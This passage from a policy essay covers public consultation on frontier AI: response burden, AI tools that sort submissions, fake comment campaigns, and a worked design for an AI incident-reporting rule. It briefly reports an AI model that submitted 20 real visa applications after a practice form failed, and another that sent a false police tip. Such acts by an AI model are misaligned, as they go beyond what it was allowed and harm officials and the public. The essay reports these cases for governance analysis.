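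On every day from 9 April to 7 November, at least one of these 13 calls was open. Five were open at once on all but one day between 13 May and 10 June. Six of the 13 were mainly about AI, and they came straight after the last round of comments on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

If each response took the British average of 2.06 days, answering all 13 would take about 27 working days, or more than five weeks. A specialist group would need less time because it need not respond on telecoms networks and can reuse its earlier text, but anyone who also follows national consultations, technical standards or another country's rules would need more.

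Civil society groups say they lack the staff for this. Small ones had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that they struggled to keep up with the drafts of the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2023 that the time involved was one of the main barriers keeping such groups out of the committees that write Europe's technical standards for AI. These groups have a reason to emphasise the difficulty, because they want more access to officials, but developers with whole policy departments rarely make the same complaint. Nobody appears to have recorded how many calls these groups skipped, or why. Canada's rival People's Consultation received 65 submissions, which could reflect tired groups, poor publicity or a small field.

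### Software that reads the responses

Governments have put most of their effort into the problem officials face in analysing responses. The British government runs around 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million analysing the responses, or about £40,000 per consultation, according to the official page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Department for Transport holds around 55 a year, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*.

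The government's own tool, Consult, uses AI to suggest the main themes in the answers to each question and then assigns every answer to one or more of them. People check the results. One test was a review of the water industry in England and Wales. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking its work. If 22 hours was the total, they had about 1.6 seconds for each response, so they must have checked a sample or the themes rather than read every response.

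The government has published more about Consult's accuracy than Canada's ministry did about the models it used. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. If human reviewers and the tool each apply 100 labels and 76 of them match, the score is 0.76.

| Consultation | F1 score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
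| Scottish Government, on cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Reviewers left the labels on 60% of responses unchanged |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | Human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other |
| Department for Work and Pensions, on disability benefits | 0.816 | Reviewers left 73% unchanged; two reviewers agreed exactly on 65% |

French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) add in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* that in the Scottish case the tool and the experts ranked the themes in almost the same order. The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. For the benefits consultation, the UK government had 125 people review 87,738 responses, about 700 each.

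On this evidence, Consult sorts answers about as consistently as people do, which is a lower standard than it sounds because people often disagree. The government was also evaluating its own product. Reviewers who see a finished label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one, so counting unchanged labels can overstate how often they agree with the tool. To address this, the Department for Transport tested its tool both in a live pilot, where reviewers could see and amend the tool's analysis, and in a blind comparison with analysts' work, which is the better test.

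The larger problem is that a tool can score well by ranking common themes correctly and still miss a fault in the proposal that only one engineer spotted. Officials in the MHRA study gave most weight to new evidence, so a tool that only counts themes may be weakest at finding what they value most. An evaluator could test for this by planting a few unusual but important arguments among thousands of ordinary responses and checking whether any reached the summary.

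Beth Noveck, an American specialist in digital government, proposes broader standards for AI summaries in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026). She argues that a summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements, that readers should be able to trace each claim to the original responses, and that the people it describes should be able to challenge it. Some products already allow a version of this. *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (Consultation Guru, 2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that records small-group discussions and analyses them while the participants are still in the room to correct the results. The same article warns that a more accurate analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative.

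None of this saves respondents any time, and it could take up more of it. A ministry that can sort 50,000 answers for £240 has less reason to hesitate before issuing another call, but a charity still needs two days to write each response.

### AI that asks the questions, and AI that answers them

An AI interviewer might reduce the burden on the public by replacing a long form with a conversation, asking about subjects the person knows, and following up when an answer is vague. In 2024, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer who asked the same questions about politics, and found the method workable. In 2025, Anthropic used its Claude model to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. But students and volunteers are easy to interview, and neither project tested whether people would keep agreeing to repeated interviews. A developer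 that uses its own product to ask people about AI also has to show that the product doesn't steer their answers.

Software can also write responses, which adds to the officials' backlog. Fake comments were a problem before modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million generated by one college student. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people in a test did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them.

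Today's language models write far better than earlier ones, so a campaign can now give each supporter a letter with its own wording and anecdote. Officials can no longer read a standard letter once and count the copies, because they can't recognise them, and sorting software may treat the letters as thousands of independent views.

The same tools could help people who were left out before. A small charity could cut two days of drafting to half a day, and someone who writes English with difficulty could explain clearly how an automated benefits decision affected her. A ban on machine-written responses would exclude these people too, and officials couldn't enforce it. They could check that each respondent is a real person, but every check makes responding more work and may deter people who fear the authority they are criticising.

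## How could public input on frontier AI be structured so that its promises can be kept?

Civic Canopy (2025), an American non-profit, warns that organisers often promise people more influence than they can give. Identity checks and better software will not solve this problem.

As a working rule, an organiser should choose the highest level of involvement whose promise it can keep, and shouldn't consult at all if nothing is open to change. To apply this rule, the organiser can imagine the answer it would least like to receive. It can promise to consult if it could consider that answer seriously and publish an honest reason for rejecting it. It can promise to collaborate if it could adopt most of the answer. It can promise to empower people only if it has the legal power to carry out whatever they decide, and is prepared to do so.

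Some decisions don't need the highest level of public involvement. In a commentary published by Essential Energy, an Australian electricity company, a practitioner calls it a waste of time to collaborate on something simple that few people care about, but warns that a quick consultation on a highly complex matter may force the organiser to start again. The Policy Project's *Community Engagement Design Tool* (2023) helps New Zealand's officials pick a suitable level for each project, but one project can contain several decisions that may need different levels.

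### An illustration: which AI incidents must developers report?

Suppose a new law requires developers to report serious incidents involving AI agents and lets a regulator decide which incidents count and how soon developers must report them. Australia faces a similar choice. Its government plans to make reporting compulsory, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the deadline is still unclear.

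Elsewhere, lawmakers have often set the deadline themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027, and "without undue delay" in the EU. New York has a new office that can write rules under its law (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office shouldn't ask the public whether 72 hours is too long, because the law already sets that deadline.

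A short deadline achieves little if hardly anything counts as an incident. The three state laws use much the same narrow definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it. In October 2026, American federal agencies published a broader definition in voluntary guidance. Under it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

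*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies this definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident, although nobody was hurt.

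The imaginary regulator divides its decision into parts and makes a separate promise for each.

| Question | Level | Who takes part | What they see | Time | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers report at all? | Inform | Everyone | The law and a temporary rule, in plain language | None needed | None, because the law has settled it |
| Which events matter enough to report, and when should the public hear? | Collaborate | A citizens' panel of 60 | Accounts of 20 past incidents, without secret details, and what each option would catch | 10 weeks, with four weekend meetings | Point by point, at a meeting with the head of the regulator |
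| How should the rule define those events? | Involve | Developers, outside testers, hospitals, banks and researchers | Every draft, and which of the 20 incidents it covers | 8 weeks, with three workshops | A list of changes and reasons with each draft |
| How long should developers have? | Consult | Anyone, through an open call | The draft rule and the case for and against three deadlines | 8 weeks | A reasoned reply within six weeks |
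| What happened in a particular incident? | Inform | Everyone | A summary checked by an independent reviewer | None needed | None, but the panel reviews the summaries each year |

The panel gets the most influence because its question is mainly about values. The regulator can promise to collaborate with the panel, since the law permits almost any answer the panel might give, but it can't promise to empower the panel, because the law makes the regulator responsible for the rule. If the panel wanted developers to report every near miss and the regulator could read only a tenth of the reports, the panel and the regulator would have to look for a narrower requirement together.

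The panel would also have to weigh candour against accountability. Hoefer points out that a frank report shows a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which encourage early reports by limiting the legal risk of making them. These might produce more reports, but they could also let some companies escape penalties they deserved.

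Developers attend the same workshops as everyone else, unlike in the EU's drafting process. The regulator needs the other participants because developers don't see everything. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) told New York that the developer of an openly available model can't easily observe what goes wrong when other people run it, so reporting should cover the whole supply chain. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) responded to a European Commission consultation by objecting that the draft guidance assumed a single system causes each failure, when several agents can cause harm together.

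The open call has to include a question about when the deadline starts, as well as how long it is. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and the police heard in early October, so a 72-hour limit from discovery would have shortened the delay by days at most. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. A limit that runs from discovery shortens only the second of these delays. It could even give developers a reason to check their agents' activity less often, so the draft rule should also set how often they must check.

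The panel works in weeks 1 to 10, the workshops run in weeks 9 to 16, and the open call runs in weeks 17 to 24. The regulator publishes the final rule and its reply in week 30. This takes about seven months, compared with the ten estimated earlier for a single new panel, because this panel's members have already been recruited. Meanwhile, a temporary rule requires developers who discover that an agent has entered someone else's system without permission to report it within 72 hours. The rule expires after a year, so the regulator can't quietly make it permanent.

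### The burden on one policy officer

Even this design takes time from organisations with few staff. The annual burden is the number of calls multiplied by the hours each response takes, divided by the hours in a working year. None of these figures is known for groups that follow AI policy, so any estimate relies on assumptions.

One recent call gives a rough idea of how long a response takes. On 8 October 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents with 45 questions, according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). At 20 minutes a question, a full response would take 15 hours, close to the British average of about two days. A hypothetical charity answers 24 calls a year, slightly below the rate at which the European Commission opened its 13 digital calls in 2025. Its only policy officer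 works 1,650 hours a year, or 220 days of seven and a half hours.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a year | Share of the working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 24 × 15 | 360 | 22% |
| Twelve calls merged into six joint ones | 12 × 15 + 6 × 20 | 300 | 18% |
| Joint calls, with a quarter of the work reused | 300 × 0.75 | 225 | 14% |
| The same, with payment for 100 hours | 225 − 100 | 125 unpaid | 8% unpaid |

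Joint calls save only a sixth of the time, because a call from two regulators is longer than a call from one, but they are feasible. Earlier in 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, had also asked how AI agents might develop, according to Investment International's *FCA's Sheldon Mills to lead review*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the FCA, the ICO and the competition and communications regulators have since issued a joint statement on agents. These regulators could ask common factual questions once and keep separate questions for their own areas of law.

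For organisations to reuse answers, regulators would need to let them file their standard evidence once and then submit only what had changed. Paying charities to respond means they no longer have to fund all of the work themselves, though it doesn't reduce the work. At £35 an hour, paying 50 small organisations for 100 hours each would cost £175,000 a year, less than 1% of the estimated £20 million the British government spends on analysing responses. An independent fund should make the payments regardless of what a group says, since a charity may hesitate to criticise an authority that pays it.

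The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a response takes 30 hours, every figure before payment doubles. The savings would disappear if ministries responded to easier consultations by holding more of them.

### Commitments and records

Before consulting the public, the regulator should publish a commitment to respond. The commitment would state who will reply, the date of the reply, and the grounds on which the regulator may reject a recommendation, such as a legal limit or a cost above a stated sum. The regulator could also give its current plan to an independent evaluator, who would publish it after the consultation to show whether the consultation had changed anything.

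A public record would link each contribution to a decision. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal, a Participation Ledger for AI systems used by cities and other public bodies. The ledger is a database that gives each contribution an identifier and records the terms on which the contributor agreed to its use and any payment. When the system's maintainers change it, they record which contributions led to the change and attach a test that shows how the system behaved before and after. They run the test again on later versions.

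In Mushkani's example, workshop participants notice that an image generator's pictures of a waterfront leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The maintainers correct this and add a test with fixed prompts. When a later version fails the test, a community representative issues a "capability voucher" that pauses the generator until someone repairs it. The people who contributed the test receive "participation credits", which the organisation can convert into payment.

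The same idea would work for the reporting rule. Suppose a hospital manager writes during the open call that when a developer's agent has entered a system, the developer should warn the system's owner at the same time as it tells the regulator. The record would show her comment, the clause it changed and the reason. Each time officials amended the definition, they could check which of the 20 past incidents it still covered. If it no longer covered the visa applications, anyone could see that the rule had become weaker, even if the amendment looked like a technical correction.

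So far Mushkani has tested the ledger only on paper. One check showed that a machine-readable template could hold sample entries. Another compared the public documents of four urban-planning projects with five things the ledger should record. Three of the projects clearly explained how they had recruited people and one gave its terms of payment, but none fully traced contributions to particular changes. Mushkani had co-written papers on three of the four, so a lack of sympathy for the projects doesn't explain the gaps. Nobody has yet shown that a ledger gives participants more influence in a working system.

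The proposal also creates risks, most of which Mushkani acknowledges. An authority could use the record to track its critics, people could submit poor tests to earn credits, and officials could fill in every field without sharing any power. Filling in the fields takes time that small groups lack. The vouchers work only within an organisation that has agreed to honour them. A health service could pause its own use of a chatbot this way, but it couldn't stop the developer from releasing the model. For an ordinary open call, a numbered list of comments and decisions would provide much of the benefit with far less work.

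### A standing panel, a calendar and an evaluator

The seven-month timetable depends on a standing citizens' panel. The regulator could choose 300 people by lottery, teach them the basics of frontier AI, and draw 60 of them for each new question. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI. It cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey shows that many people feel left out, but it does not show that a panel would change this when few of them would ever serve on it.

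A shared calendar would list every planned call on AI for the coming year, with its subject, its dates and the decision it will inform. Regulators would have to enter each call three months before it opened, so they could spot overlapping calls in time to merge or move them. The calendar should also show when the regulator's reply to each call is due, so that respondents don't have to search for the date. The ICO, for example, says its call on agents will inform guidance due in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*).

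Finally, an independent evaluator should compare the final rule with the plan the regulator deposited, check a sample of entries in the public record, and ask participants whether the reply described their views correctly. The evaluator should also ask people who dropped out why they left. The regulator should pay for the evaluation in advance and have no power to delay its publication.

### Why officials hold back

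These measures expose officials to more criticism, which is already one of their fears. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) examined what leads British government departments to involve the public in decisions about data and technology, and what stops them. Its author, Judith Townend, interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists in spring and summer 2026, with a focus on justice and education. She first asked them about a hypothetical case, a version of "story completion" that let them speak frankly without accusing their own department.

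Most of the interviewees described a risk-averse culture in which colleagues feared what would happen if they opened their work to the public and the media. The other main obstacles were a lack of money and time. The interviewees thought senior leaders needed to set aside a budget, and that departments needed internal champions who could explain what public involvement adds. They also saw the government's push for AI as an opportunity, because well-designed public involvement exercises on AI could make the civil service more willing to involve people in other decisions.

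Eight interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. All eight people had worked on participation, so the study's evidence about reluctant officials comes mainly from their more willing colleagues, and Connected by Data itself promotes public involvement. The account is still plausible, because officials are rarely blamed for consulting nobody, but may have to defend an awkward response in the newspapers if they publish it.

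The study recommends starting small, training officials, rewarding them for this work and paying for independent evaluations. For the reporting rule, starting small could mean trying the public record on the open call before extending it to the workshops. Encouragement may not be enough, because a department that fears scrutiny can avoid writing a demanding reply by not consulting at all. A duty to reply therefore works best alongside a duty to consult on important rules.

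### Insiders, emergencies and elected legislatures

A standing panel could become a group of insiders. Members who meet officials several times a year may adopt their vocabulary and learn which recommendations will please them, and developers would know whom to lobby. No study seems to have measured this in citizens' panels, but it happens easily enough on other committees. In the German-speaking community of Belgium, which has had a permanent system since 2019, a small council of citizens with limited terms chooses the topics, and a new group drawn by lottery considers each one. The regulator could copy this and replace a third of the panel's 300 members every year. The panel would lose some experience, and new members would depend more on whoever briefs them, so the briefings should come from someone other than the regulator's staff.

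A binding duty to reply need not slow urgent decisions, because the reply can come after the decision. According to Head Topics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a security flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, which is too short for a panel to meet. In an emergency, the regulator could order a developer to disconnect an agent at once and publish its reasons within 30 days. The panel would have helped decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and would review the order afterwards. Officials might be tempted to call too many decisions urgent, so each emergency order should expire after a fixed period unless the regulator justifies its renewal to Parliament.

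The most serious objection is that elected legislatures already represent the public. Voters can't remove 60 people chosen by lottery the way they can remove their representatives. This is a good reason not to let a panel overrule Parliament, and regulators sometimes recognise the same limit on their own authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's head, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator's remit might eventually have to change to deal with AI tools that give financial information. He said this was a question for society and Parliament, and that the FCA shouldn't settle it alone.

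Legislatures leave many value judgements to officials. The FCA, for example, confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to "significant" AI failures and near misses. Someone has to decide what is significant, and MPs won't vote on every case. Without a panel's advice, officials who have heard mainly from the industry would often decide such questions. A panel should therefore send its report to the responsible parliamentary committee as well as to the regulator. If MPs disagree with the report, their view should prevail, but they should explain their reasons to the panel members they asked to serve.
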